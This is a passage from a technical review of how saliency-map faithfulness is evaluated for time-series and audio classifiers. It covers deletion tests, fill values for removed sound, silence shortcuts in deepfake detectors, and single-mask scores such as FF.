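Ranking points without regard to sign moves the same map from best to worst of the three on the first measure. The signed ranking shows which points support the prediction, while the unsigned ranking shows which points affect it in either direction. The usual deletion test avoids most of the cancellation if it removes positive parts first, but this isn't possible for maps without signs.

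A weakness of CPD is that any fluctuation raises the total, including erratic responses to unfamiliar inputs. Jang and colleagues also warn that deliberately alternating positive and negative points can inflate the score. *TimeSliver* (2026) instead tests the two signs separately. For positive values, it keeps only the top-ranked time points and retrains the model. For negative values, it masks the 2% or 5% of points that count most strongly against the prediction and checks whether the predicted class becomes more probable.

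### Frequency bands in machine sounds

Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) applied a retraining test to audio in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*. They studied a detector that learns from recordings of machines running normally and gives new recordings an anomaly score. The data covered 14 types of machine, in clips of 6 to 18 seconds. They divided each spectrogram into five bands of 1,600 Hz, set one band at a time to zero, and trained and tested the detector without that band.

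The table shows detection performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random faulty recording scores higher than a random normal one. The development and evaluation sets contain different machines.

| Band removed | Development | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| 0–1,600 Hz | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,600–3,200 Hz | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| 3,200–4,800 Hz | 71.0% | 70.9% |
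| 4,800–6,400 Hz | 70.9% | 66.9% |
| 6,400–8,000 Hz | 76.8% | 69.0% |

They scored a map by averaging its relevance within each band, then computing the rank correlation between these averages and the absolute changes in the anomaly score when each band was missing.

| Method | Average correlation | Range across machines |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.884 | 0.529 to 0.976 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | −0.253 to 0.922 |
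| Integrated gradients | 0.530 | 0.353 to 0.949 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.400 | 0.090 to 0.751 |

The paper is ambiguous about whether the changes in score came from retrained detectors, which affects how to read these correlations. Its overview describes retraining for each band, but its definition of the change mentions only masking a band and comparing the outputs.

If the detectors were retrained, the main objection applies. Suppose a worn bearing produces a tone at 1,000 Hz and an overtone at 2,000 Hz, and the original detector uses only the lower tone. A new detector trained without the lowest band can learn to use the overtone, so the score may hardly change. A map that correctly marks the lowest band would then get a poor correlation.

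If the model was not retrained, the test is a coarse form of occlusion, and using zeros as the fill value may still affect the results. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that Occlusion's high correlation partly reflects its similarity to the test. The result is therefore weak evidence that Occlusion is the most faithful of the four methods, but it shows that the methods identify different bands as important.

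A faithful map should mark a band whose removal improves detection, because a noisy band can mislead a detector only if the detector uses it. Buck and colleagues write instead that a reliable map should play down such bands. Their reported p-values also don't fit the correlations, so comparisons on individual machines deserve little weight. For SmoothGrad, a correlation of 0.751 on valves has a p-value of 0.542, while a correlation of 0.090 on bandsaws has one of 0.000, even though each machine has the same number of test recordings.

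### Scores that differ by class

An average score can hide large differences between classes. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using four standard datasets of sensor and electrical measurements. They tested five saliency methods on two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, with up to 300 test series per class. They used six fills, including zero, noise and a local average, as well as nine constants from −2 to 2.

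They removed 2% of each series at a time, up to 50%, and computed the degradation score:

$$\text{DS}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[f(x^{(i)}_{\text{least first}})-f(x^{(i)}_{\text{most first}})\right]$$

This is the average gap between the outputs when the least relevant points are removed first and when the most relevant points are removed first. Higher is better. If removal continued to the end with a fixed fill, this score would be essentially the same as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

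Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the average score to expose differences between classes. For two classes, the penalty is half the absolute difference between their average scores, so with equal numbers from each class, the adjusted score is the lower of the two averages. On the FordA dataset, Occlusion maps for InceptionTime had an average score of 0.205 with a zero fill but an adjusted score of −0.001, so one class averaged about 0.41 and the other about zero. With the same maps and model, the average would be about 0.04 if the low-scoring class had nine times as many series as the other, and about 0.37 if the imbalance were reversed.

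Baer and colleagues propose as an explanation that the fill value can resemble one of the classes. Suppose a classifier gives a series made entirely of zeros a probability of 0.8 for "normal" and 0.2 for "faulty". If it gives the correct class 0.95 on both an intact normal series and an intact faulty one, replacing every value with zero lowers that probability by 0.15 for the normal series and by 0.75 for the faulty one. Even perfect saliency maps of normal series could then get low scores.

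The tests with constants fit this explanation. For Occlusion maps on FordB, a similar dataset, the adjusted score on InceptionTime was −0.076 with a constant of −1, 0.015 with zero and 0.039 with 0.5. The best constant varied between datasets and networks, as it should if it depends on what each network learned. Running the classifier on a series made only of the fill would test this more directly.

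A class may also have no evidence to remove. If "normal" means only that no fault pattern is present, no small set of points supports that answer, and a score near zero is correct. A fill that resembles the class can also produce a score near zero, so the score alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

### Planted segments

In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used artificial data to find out whether the maps or the test caused such differences. They generated series of 150 time steps from random noise and added one pattern (a level shift, pulse, wave or rising trend) at a random position in each. The classes differed in the pattern's height in four datasets (1 for class 0 and 2 for class 1) and in its length in the other four (30 or 60 steps).

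They trained the same two kinds of network and made saliency maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and Occlusion. They measured how well the highest-ranked points matched the planted segment, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. They also computed the degradation score, replacing as many steps as the segment contained with zeros or noise.

The match with the planted segment was better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets. The degradation score was better for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each dataset and class, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged only from −0.18 to 0.291. The results for Occlusion maps on waves of different heights, with a zero fill, show the pattern for one network but not the other:

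| Network | Match, class 0 | Match, class 1 | Degradation score, class 0 | Degradation score, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |
| InceptionTime | 0.219 | 0.681 | 0.417 | 0.428 |

The detailed results suggest that most of the conflict comes from ResNet. For pulses, waves and trends, the paper reports 36 comparisons between the classes for each network. The degradation score favored class 0 in 32 of them on ResNet but in only 12 on InceptionTime, where it mostly agreed with the planted segments. This suggests that the conflict depends on how the network responds to the fill and isn't inherent in comparing the two measures.

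Baer and colleagues offer a different explanation for the low scores that both measures gave on level shifts. A network can recognize a shift by the points where the level changes and ignore the flat stretch between them. A map that marks only those points may be faithful, but it covers little of the planted segment.

### Whether the model learned the planted pattern

A planted segment shows where the researchers put the evidence, but the model may have learned to use something else. In *xaitimesynth*, a software package for building such datasets, Baer (2026) states the usual assumption that a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted pattern if nothing else distinguishes the classes. The assumption fails if generating the data also creates a shortcut, such as a difference in the classes' overall statistics.

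The 2025 experiment may contain such a shortcut. Baer and colleagues standardized the series before training. If they standardized each series separately, a stronger planted pattern would shrink the background noise more. A 60-step wave of height 1 would leave noise with a standard deviation of about 0.91, while a wave of height 2 would leave about 0.75. A network could then distinguish many of the series by the noise outside the planted segment. A saliency map that correctly showed this would match the planted segment poorly. In that case the planted answer would be wrong, and the degradation score might be right. Whether the networks used this shortcut is unknown.

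Even without a shortcut, high accuracy shows only that the model uses something in the segment. If ten steps of a 60-step wave are enough to identify it, a faithful map may leave out the other 50. Two of the measures in Baer's package don't require a map to cover the whole segment. One computes the share of the map's total relevance that falls inside the segment, and the other checks whether the map's highest value falls there.

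Jang and colleagues also point out that a model may not use the planted points. On one of their synthetic datasets, Extrmask matched the planted points better than their own method, with a precision score of 0.978 against 0.926, but had a lower CPD, 0.174 against 0.208. They take this as a sign that Extrmask describes the data better than it describes the model. That conclusion relies on CPD, a metric they designed, which depends on how the model responds when points are removed.

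*GRAIL* (2026) combines the approaches. It tests each method on planted segments and also scores it under two removal rules, one that uses a neutral fill and one that generates realistic replacements. Agreement among all three results would be stronger evidence than any one alone, although a shortcut could still make the planted test misleading.

Researchers can check for a shortcut by standardizing two series from different classes and then swapping their planted segments. If each prediction changes to match the new segment, the model uses the segment. If the predictions stay the same, the model is using the background, and the planted segment is the wrong reference for judging its saliency maps.

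## What to put in place of removed sound

Most sound classifiers need an input of fixed length, so a deletion test has to replace the removed part of a recording with another sound. On photographs, changing the fill value can change how saliency methods rank. Audio adds a further difficulty, because many classifiers have learned to recognize silence, hum and noise.

### What "zero" means

A run of zeros in a waveform is silence, but a zero in a spectrogram usually means average energy, because software commonly shifts the log-energies so that their average is zero. *SpecAugment* (2019), which trains speech recognizers on spectrograms with random gaps, gives this shift as the reason its zero fill equals the mean. Another common fill is the lowest value in the clip, which is close to the background noise at the quietest moment.

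The settings of the Audio Spectrogram Transformer (AST), a widely used sound classifier, show how far apart these fills are. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists an average log-energy of $\mu=-4.27$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma=4.57$, and a usage note in Hugging Face's *Audio Spectrogram Transformer* recommends scaling inputs to a standard deviation of 0.5. A cell with log-energy $s$ therefore enters the model as

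$$z=\frac{s-\mu}{2\sigma}$$

Suppose a cell in a loud vowel has a log-energy of 0.30, a cell in a pause has −9.00, and the lowest cell in the clip has −10.00. A difference of 1 is about 4.3 decibels (dB). Digital silence has no energy, and its logarithm would be minus infinity, so software sets a minimum, which here is −15.94.

| Fill | Log-energy | Model input | Effect on the loud cell | Effect on the pause |
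|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in the scaled spectrogram | −4.27 | 0.00 | 20 dB quieter | 21 dB louder |
| Lowest value in the clip | −10.00 | −0.63 | 45 dB quieter | 4 dB quieter |
| Zero in the waveform | −15.94 | −1.28 | 71 dB quieter | 30 dB quieter |

Zeros in the scaled spectrogram represent steady broadband noise, much louder than the pause they replace. "Zero fill" may therefore refer to very different sounds in different papers.

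### Five fills for a singing-voice detector

Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) ran what appears to be the first systematic test of fills for audio explanations, in *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*. They studied a network that takes 1.6 seconds of music and estimates the probability that someone is singing at the central moment. They explained its outputs with SoundLIME, a version of LIME for audio. SoundLIME divides the spectrogram into ten time segments or ten frequency bands, replaces random combinations of these segments with a fill, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Each explanation consists of the three segments with the largest weights.

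Mishra and colleagues compared five fills: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, the lowest value in the excerpt, the average value in the excerpt, and random noise. They first explained eight excerpts with each fill. For seven of the eight, no segment appeared in all five explanations. For one excerpt that the network rated 91.5% likely to contain singing, the explanation made with the zero fill contained segments 1, 4 and 3, while the one made with the average fill contained 5, 7 and 8.

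Random sampling could have caused some of this variation, so they checked whether repeated runs gave the same explanation. With 70,000 samples per explanation, every fill except the dataset minimum gave explanations about as stable as those made with zero. They dropped the dataset minimum and compared the other four fills on 1,800 excerpts from two music collections. Explanations made with the average were the closest to those made with zero, which makes sense if zero in the scaled spectrogram is an average. Explanations made with noise often had no segment in common with those made with zero.

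To choose among the fills, Mishra and colleagues built excerpts in which they knew which segments contained vocals. They took songs with separate vocal and instrumental tracks, cut each excerpt into ten segments, and replaced three instrumental segments with vocals from the same moments. A good explanation should select those three. The table covers the 656 excerpts in which the network correctly detected singing. Its last row gives the results expected from choosing three segments at random.

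| Fill | All three correct | At least two correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average value in the excerpt | about 34% | 83.7% |
| Zero | 23.9% | 80.8% |
| Noise | 18.4% | 80.0% |
| Lowest value in the excerpt | 7.2% | 62.7% |
| Random choice | 0.8% | 18.3% |

Mishra and colleagues concluded that the average is the most suitable fill for explanations over time for this network. The lowest value, which was the closest of the four to silence, did worst. The planted answer is imperfect. The network classifies only the central moment, so a vocal segment near the edge may have had little influence on its output, and a faithful explanation could leave it out. Mishra and colleagues point out that the vocal segments also had no accompaniment, unlike the singing in the training data.

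This experiment tested SoundLIME, which generates explanations, and did not compute deletion scores. The result is still relevant to deletion scores because both procedures use the network's outputs for partly filled inputs. SoundLIME fits its weights to the outputs for random combinations of filled and intact segments, and a deletion curve over ten segments plots the outputs for 11 combinations. A fill that changes the outputs enough to change the weights is likely to change the curve too. The experiment doesn't show whether it would also change which saliency method scores best.

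The average isn't the best fill for every model. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues, 2025) compared digital silence with noise on recordings with known event times. Explanations matched the events better with noise for a network that counts drum kicks, and better with silence for AST's "speech", "music" and "dog" outputs. Those three outputs come from one model, so the model may matter more than the type of sound.

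Bolaños and colleagues also measured how far the output fell when they masked the top-ranked 1% to 50% of each recording. Each percentage gives one point on a deletion curve. SHAP was the best method for the drum recordings by this measure, but the worst when judged against the known times of the kicks.

### How classifiers label the fill alone

A simple check is to run a classifier on the fill alone. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues did this in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026), using 1,100 clips from AudioSet, a large collection of labeled sounds. They tested AST and two versions of the convolutional network PANNs, one trained with SpecAugment's random gaps and one without. The zero fill is digital silence, the mean fill holds each frequency at its average level for the clip, and the noise fill varies randomly around a level set in the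 same way. The table gives the most common top label and its average confidence.

| Fill | AST | PANNs without SpecAugment | PANNs with SpecAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Silence, 0.61 | Silence, 0.33 | Music, 0.19 |
| Mean | Mains hum, 0.69 | Buzzer, 0.22 | Sine wave, 0.51 |
| Noise | White noise, 0.47 | White noise, 0.34 | Static, 0.23 |

García-Peguinho and colleagues conclude that no fill is neutral. But most of the labels that classifiers give these fills are reasonable descriptions, and they don't necessarily distort a deletion score. AudioSet classifiers score each class separately, so a high score for "silence" need not lower the score for "dog". The clearest problem arises when the fill resembles the class under test. If a map correctly marks the sound of a hair dryer and the test replaces that sound with noise, the output for "hair dryer" may stay high, which gives the correct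 map a bad score.

They also examined partly filled clips. Let $d$ be the change in all 527 class logits between the fully filled clip and the original, and let $\Delta v$ be the change between the fully filled clip and a partly filled one. Then

$$\Delta v=\tau d+v_\perp$$

where $\tau$ measures progress toward the original output and $v_\perp$ is movement in other directions. This sideways movement made up 41% to 53% of the total for AST and 67% to 77% for the two PANNs networks. A saliency score that tracks a single class can't detect it. But a perfectly neutral fill could also produce sideways movement. If a clip contains a dog and a speaker, restoring only the dog moves the output toward "dog" and not toward "speech". The percentages therefore don't measure how much distortion the fill caused.

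Silence can also have odd effects on models that generate text. *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words* (Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues, 2026) replaced the soundtracks of videos with silence and kept each model's original caption fixed. In both versions of MiniCPM-o, the average logit of words describing the events rose. In the newer version, silence and black frames together raised the median logit from 106.75 to 129.38. The logits of other words may also have risen, so the original words didn't necessarily become more probable, but the silence clearly did more than remove information. In a more direct example from *MECAT* (2025), several audio language models asked to describe two silent clips reported speech, such as a voice saying "Thank you", while others correctly reported none.

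### Silence as evidence of a fake

Deepfake speech detectors are an especially clear case, because silence itself can help separate fake recordings from genuine ones. Researchers usually judge these detectors by the equal error rate (EER). A detector scores each recording and accepts it as genuine if the score passes a threshold. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes it accepts equals the share of genuine recordings it rejects. Guessing gives an EER of 50%.

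In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) found that genuine recordings in ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset, tend to have longer silences at the start and end than fakes do. A small network given only the length of the opening silence reached an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1%. When they trimmed the silence from the test recordings, a stronger detector's EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

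More recent detectors show the same weakness. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a general-purpose speech model. Trimming silence from the test recordings raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) tested a different detector by altering pauses, frequency content and loudness, and found that altering the pauses had the largest effect.

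The kind of silence used as a fill also affects the score. A microphone picks up faint background noise even when nobody speaks, but *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that some speech synthesizers output exact zeros in pauses. A detector can learn to treat exact zeros as a sign of a fake. A deletion test that fills gaps with zeros then adds that sign to every recording. As a result, the "genuine" output for a genuine recording falls quickly whichever parts the map ranks first, and the "fake" output for a fake recording stays high even if the map is correct. Cutting the segments out and joining the ends avoids the fill but shortens the recording, and removing pauses this way makes genuine recordings more like the fakes in ASVspoof 2019.

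### When the fill is evidence for a class

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite kind of fill, one that resembles genuine silence. They studied three detectors (AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS) that take WavLM's internal vectors as input, one for every 20 milliseconds. They first used integrated gradients to find the most influential stretches of 100 recordings, which three researchers then listened to and labeled. AASIST seemed to depend mainly on pauses and background sound, CA-MHFA on individual speech sounds, and SLS on word boundaries and the overall frequency content.

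They then checked these conclusions by editing the vectors throughout the test set of ASVspoof 5, a newer dataset. In one edit, they replaced each non-speech vector with a mix of 10% of the original and 90% of the average vector for silence in genuine recordings. In another, they replaced the vectors of loud speech sounds with the average of their nearest unedited neighbors. The last two columns use the threshold from before the edit.

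| Edit | Detector | EER before | EER after | Fakes accepted | Genuine rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | AASIST | 4.06% | 5.08% | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| Silence | SLS | 3.98% | 4.54% | 47.01% | 0.90% |
| Silence | CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.32% | 5.50% | 5.19% |
| Loud sounds | AASIST | 4.06% | 17.81% | 22.41% | 8.73% |
| Loud sounds | SLS | 3.98% | 4.03% | 5.64% | 3.20% |
| Loud sounds | CA-MHFA | 5.26% | 5.17% | 5.12% | 5.20% |

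After the silence edit, AASIST accepted almost every fake, yet its EER rose by only about one percentage point. Both can happen because the EER is calculated at a new threshold after the edit. Suppose three fakes score −3, −2 and −1, three genuine recordings score 1, 2 and 3, and the threshold is 0. If an edit adds 5 to every score, the fakes score 2, 3 and 4 and the genuine recordings score 6, 7 and 8. The detector now accepts every fake at the old threshold, but a threshold of 5 still separates the two groups.

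Staněk and colleagues read the 99.99% as confirmation that AASIST relies on pauses. AASIST's score does respond strongly to the pauses. But the EER changed little, so AASIST could still separate fakes from genuine recordings almost as well after the pauses lost most of their information. The large shift therefore comes mainly from the silence the edit added, which resembles that of a genuine recording. Repeating the edit with the average silence of fake recordings would test this. If the fill is responsible, the scores should shift toward "fake", or at least much less toward "genuine".

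A deletion test with this fill would behave like the fixed threshold, because it tracks the output. On a fake recording, a map that ranks the pauses first would get an excellent score from AASIST, since filling them makes the "fake" output drop sharply. The same map would get a poor score on a genuine recording, because the fill raises the "genuine" output. Baer and colleagues found similar differences between classes in sensor data.

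Smoothing loud speech sounds raised AASIST's EER to 17.81%, so here the detector did lose much of its ability to separate genuine speech from fakes. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treated the smoothing as a sign of a fake, which would explain why it rejected 8.73% of genuine recordings instead of 4.06%. It doesn't explain the larger rise in accepted fakes, from 4.06% to 22.41%, since an edit that looks fake should make fakes easier to catch. The smoothing probably also removed evidence of fakery or made some fakes look more natural.

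Another edit reduced the loudest peaks of each recording and then amplified the whole, which also raised the background noise. All three detectors then rejected more genuine recordings, between 8.38% and 11.93%, while the share of fakes accepted changed by less than two percentage points. The detectors had also wrongly rejected heavily compressed genuine recordings, in which the loudness is similarly flat.

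### Noise as a fill

In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) replaced removed sound with noise to compare four methods that assign importance to moments in a waveform. The methods were Grad-CAM, two versions of SHAP, and their own GATR, which combines a transformer's attention weights with the gradients of those weights. They preferred noise to zeros because the detector, which combined wav2vec2 with AASIST, had been trained with added noise.

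They replaced between 10% and 90% of each recording with noise, starting with the top-ranked moments, and computed the area under the detector's equal error rate (EER) curve. If the map is good, the EER should rise quickly. They also ran the test starting with the lowest-ranked moments, and there the EER should stay low if the map is good. The last column gives the share of the highest-ranked moments that fall in the fake parts of partly fake recordings.

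| Method | Top-ranked first (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked first (lower is better) | In the fake parts (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 0.40 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 0.44 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 0.51 |

GradientSHAP clearly won the first test but came last at locating the fake parts. Its success may come partly from its finer maps. GradientSHAP can rank each of the 16,000 values in a second of sound separately, so its top 10% may be scattered across the whole recording. GATR assigns one value to each stretch of about 20 milliseconds, so its top 10% leaves longer stretches untouched. Scattered noise could do more damage regardless of what it replaces, as scattered gaps may in images. Replacing sound in random order at each resolution would show how much this matters, but the published comparison has no random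 control.

The noise has the same variance as the whole recording, so in a pause 30 dB quieter than average, it raises the level by 30 dB. The test therefore adds a loud sound where there was almost none. The EER can also understate the effect, because it wouldn't change if noise pushed every recording's score toward "fake" by the same amount.

Grinberg and colleagues chose GATR because it did best on most of their measures. Several of these multiply the waveform by the map and check whether this changes the detector's answer or lowers its confidence. GATR preserved the answer in 99.8% of cases on ASVspoof 2019. But a map with the same value everywhere would leave the waveform unchanged and score 100%, so this result is weak evidence that GATR marks the right moments. Its lead on the partly fake recordings is better evidence, because that comparison doesn't use a fill.

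### Cuts, clicks and rescaling

Even a suitable fill can add unwanted sound where it begins and ends. If a waveform jumps from 0.5 to 0 between one value and the next, it produces a click. The click has energy at every frequency, falling by only 6 dB each time the frequency doubles, so cutting off a 200 Hz tone can add energy at 4,000 Hz, where the tone had none. Fading the sound out over a few milliseconds removes most of the click, but a word that stops without its natural echo is still unusual. Staněk and colleagues' listeners noted that AASIST and SLS often responded to abrupt cuts of this kind.

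Some detectors learn to use joins in the audio. *How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024) applied Grad-CAM to detectors trained on recordings that splice genuine and fake speech together, and found that they rely mainly on the transitions between the two. *WeDefense* (2026) repeated the analysis with its own software and again found the highest contributions at the joins. Both results depend on a saliency method, so they aren't independent proof, but joins would be a useful cue for such a detector.

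Every filled gap adds two joins, one at each end. Removing seconds 2, 3 and 4 of a recording therefore creates two joins, while removing seconds 2, 4 and 6 creates six. If a detector treats joins as signs of a fake, a saliency map with scattered peaks would get a different score from a map with one broad peak, even if the removed seconds were equally important. As with images, a fair random control therefore needs the same number of gaps as the map it is compared with, and gaps of the same length.

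Replacing one part of a recording can also change how the model processes the rest. Many programs scale a waveform so that its largest value is 1. If a bang reaches 0.8 and the next loudest sound reaches 0.2, removing the bang before scaling makes the rest of the clip four times as large as it would be with the bang left in. Calculating the scale factor from the intact clip and using it for every edited version avoids this problem.

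Replacing sound with zeros can also change how the network represents the sound that remains. WavLM's first layer normalizes its values using their mean and variance over the whole input. Elabid and Arar found that adding zeros to the end of a recording changed the fourth-layer features of the original part by 31% on average. An attention mask, which makes later layers ignore the added zeros, reduced the change but didn't remove it. Zeros in the middle of a recording alter the same mean and variance, so the drop in output after a deletion can come partly from changes to the features of sounds that the test left in place.

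### Fills seen in training

The best argument for using a fill seen in training is that the model has had no reason to treat it as evidence. If training inserts gaps or noise at random and equally often in every class, their presence doesn't help predict the label. When a fill appears only in the test, training hasn't discouraged the model from treating it as evidence.

The two PANNs networks in García-Peguinho and colleagues' experiment differ only in whether training used SpecAugment. With the zero fill, SpecAugment roughly halved the variation in sideways movement within a clip, from 14.6 to 7.5, and greatly reduced the movement itself when most of the clip was missing. It had little effect with the mean and noise fills. García-Peguinho and colleagues attribute the improvement to the network's exposure to zeros in training. But SpecAugment as first published fills gaps with the average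 log-energy, while their zero fill is digital silence. If training followed the original method, the network became more tolerant of missing sound without being trained on this exact fill.

Training a network with a fill doesn't make the fill neutral. The network trained with SpecAugment still labeled a fully silent input "music", and sideways movement still made up at least two-thirds of the change in its output. Random gaps in training are also usually short, while a deletion test eventually removes the whole input. Grinberg and colleagues replaced up to 90% of each recording with noise, which is very different from adding noise to speech that remains audible.

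Researchers can check a fill on a particular model before using it to compare maps. They insert it at random positions in recordings from every class, using the gap lengths planned for the comparison, and measure how each class output changes. If the outputs for genuine and fake recordings both move toward "fake", for example, the fill itself is evidence for that class, and a deletion score would mix its effect with that of the missing sound.

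## Overlapping sounds and time-frequency masks

Removing part of a recording often removes several sounds at once, even if the fill that replaces it is perfectly neutral. In a photograph, a dog in front of a sofa hides the part of the sofa behind it, so most pixels belong to one object. In a recording, the air pressures from a simultaneous bark and voice add together at the microphone. A spectrogram separates the two sounds only where they have energy at different frequencies.

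In *audioLIME*, Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer (2020) used this difference to argue against explaining music with rectangular regions of a spectrogram. Overlapping sounds don't hide one another, and the parts of one sound need not be next to each other. A sung note has energy at its fundamental frequency and at multiples of it, and other instruments fill the gaps. A rectangle splits the note and includes parts of the other instruments. Even a mask that covers exactly the voice's cells will damage any instrument that shares them.

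### Removing one source at a time

Haunschmid and colleagues instead remove whole sources. Their method, audioLIME, uses source separation software to estimate the individual sounds in a mixture. It splits a song into tracks such as vocals, drums, bass and piano, cuts each track into time segments, and uses these segments as the regions that LIME switches on and off.

Haunschmid and colleagues tested the explanations by giving two music-tagging networks only the top-ranked components and checking whether the tag stayed the same, which is one step of an insertion test. Across 100 songs, audioLIME's top-ranked components preserved the tag more often than SoundLIME's rectangular regions or a random choice among audioLIME's positively weighted components. The comparison with SoundLIME isn't quite fair, because the same number of components can contain very different amounts of sound in the two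 methods.

Removal by source depends on the separation software. Haunschmid and colleagues acknowledge that the software they used handled only a few types of source and could add artifacts. Models of the kind that *SAM Audio* (2025) covers have since loosened the first limit by letting a user request a sound by description, such as "dog barking". The paper's instructions for human raters still define distortion, so artifacts remain a concern. If the separated bark contains a little of the voice, removing the bark also weakens the voice. Any bark left in the recording can keep the output for "dog" high.

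### Scores for a single mask

Audio researchers often score one mask instead of a complete ranking. A mask $M$ gives each cell of the spectrogram $X$ a value from 0 to 1. The explained part is $M\odot X$, where $\odot$ multiplies cell by cell, and the remainder is $(1-M)\odot X$. Let $p$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ be the probabilities the classifier gives its original answer on the intact recording, the explained part and the remainder, respectively. The table applies the four main scores to two invented recordings.

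| Score | For one recording | $p=0.60$, $p_{\text{in}}=0.75$, $p_{\text{out}}=0.10$ | $p=0.80$, $p_{\text{in}}=0.60$, $p_{\text{out}}=0.50$ | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness on Spectra (FF) | $p-p_{\text{out}}$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | Higher |
| Average increase | 100% if $p_{\text{in}}>p$, otherwise 0% | 100% | 0% | Higher |
| Average drop | $\max(0,\,p-p_{\text{in}})/p$ | 0% | 25% | Lower |
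| Average gain | $\max(0,\,p_{\text{in}}-p)/(1-p)$ | 37.5% | 0% | Higher |

FF is a deletion test with a single step, and amounts to comprehensiveness with a mask instead of a list of words. The other three are single-step insertion tests, and average drop is close to sufficiency. A related score, input fidelity, is the share of recordings for which the classifier gives the explained part alone the same label as the full recording.

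Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022) introduced FF in *Listen to Interpret*. Their method represents a recording as a sum of learned frequency patterns whose loudness changes over time, and the test removes the patterns that the explanation selects. They warned that this removal can introduce artifacts with unpredictable effects on the classifier, so they used the median drop over all recordings instead of the mean.

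Single-cut scores depend on the size of the mask. A mask that selects the whole recording gets the best possible average drop and input fidelity, and its FF is the full difference between the model's scores for the intact recording and for silence. *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* (Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan, 2024) includes this mask as a baseline for its method, L-MAC. On environmental sounds with added white noise, the whole-recording mask had an FF of 0.34. L-MAC reached 0.33 with masks whose average value was 0.06, so removing a small part of the spectrogram had nearly the same effect as removing all of it. Adding a random mask of the same size as L-MAC's would make the comparison stronger.

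Average increase and average gain give the whole-recording mask a score of zero, but they reward masks that make the classifier more confident than it was on the original recording. L-MAC's explained parts raised its confidence for 83.62% of the noisy recordings. Removing noise makes a recording easier to classify, which is useful, but it doesn't show which parts the classifier relied on while the noise was present.

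L-MAC is also trained to optimize nearly the same quantities that the scores measure. Like Ra-NEM on images, it uses a second network to produce the mask, and training raises the probability of the original answer on the explained part and lowers it on the remainder, so its high scores have the same limits as Ra-NEM's.

### A doubtful doubling

*LMAC-TD* (Mancini, Paissan and colleagues, 2024) changed L-MAC to produce a waveform directly instead of a spectrogram mask. FF appears to double on ordinary test clips, but the two methods are nearly equal on mixtures of two clips.

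| Score | L-MAC, ordinary clips | LMAC-TD, ordinary clips | L-MAC, mixtures | LMAC-TD, mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Average increase | 36.25% | 69.75% | 60.63% | 59.50% |
| Input fidelity | 0.42 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Complexity | 4.71 | 10.53 | 9.61 | 10.35 |

The doubling is probably an error in the older figures. In the L-MAC paper, most methods' sparseness and complexity on ordinary clips are almost exactly half their values on mixtures. For the plain gradient, sparseness is 0.39 on ordinary clips and 0.76 on mixtures, and complexity is 5.48 and 11.06. These two measures should normally move in opposite directions, because a less sparse map spreads over more cells, which makes it more complex. Since both are halved, the pattern suggests that someone divided the whole table by two. Doubling L-MAC's values would give an FF of 0.40 and an average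 increase of 72.5%, which removes almost all of LMAC-TD's lead. Mancini and colleagues describe the two methods' faithfulness as comparable and present better sound quality as the main improvement.

They also describe average drop as the loss of confidence when the explained part is removed, whereas Paissan and colleagues define it in the L-MAC paper as the loss when only that part is kept. By their description, a good explanation would produce a large drop. Since both papers mark lower values as better, both probably used the L-MAC formula.

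### Wavelets and the choice of units

A test can also remove wavelets instead of spectrogram cells. Wavelets are short wave-like patterns of different lengths, and adding up enough of them at the right times and strengths reproduces a waveform. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) ranks wavelets by their effect on the output and applies deletion, insertion and FF. The table compares integrated gradients with the SmoothGrad version of the wavelet method on short environmental sounds (ESC-50) and on street recordings from New York (SONYC-UST).

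| Recordings | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower) | FF (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | Integrated gradients | 0.267 | 0.047 | 0.207 |
| Environmental | Wavelet | 0.449 | 0.252 | 0.132 |
| Street | Integrated gradients | 0.732 | 0.581 | −0.122 |
| Street | Wavelet | 0.598 | 0.674 | 0.029 |

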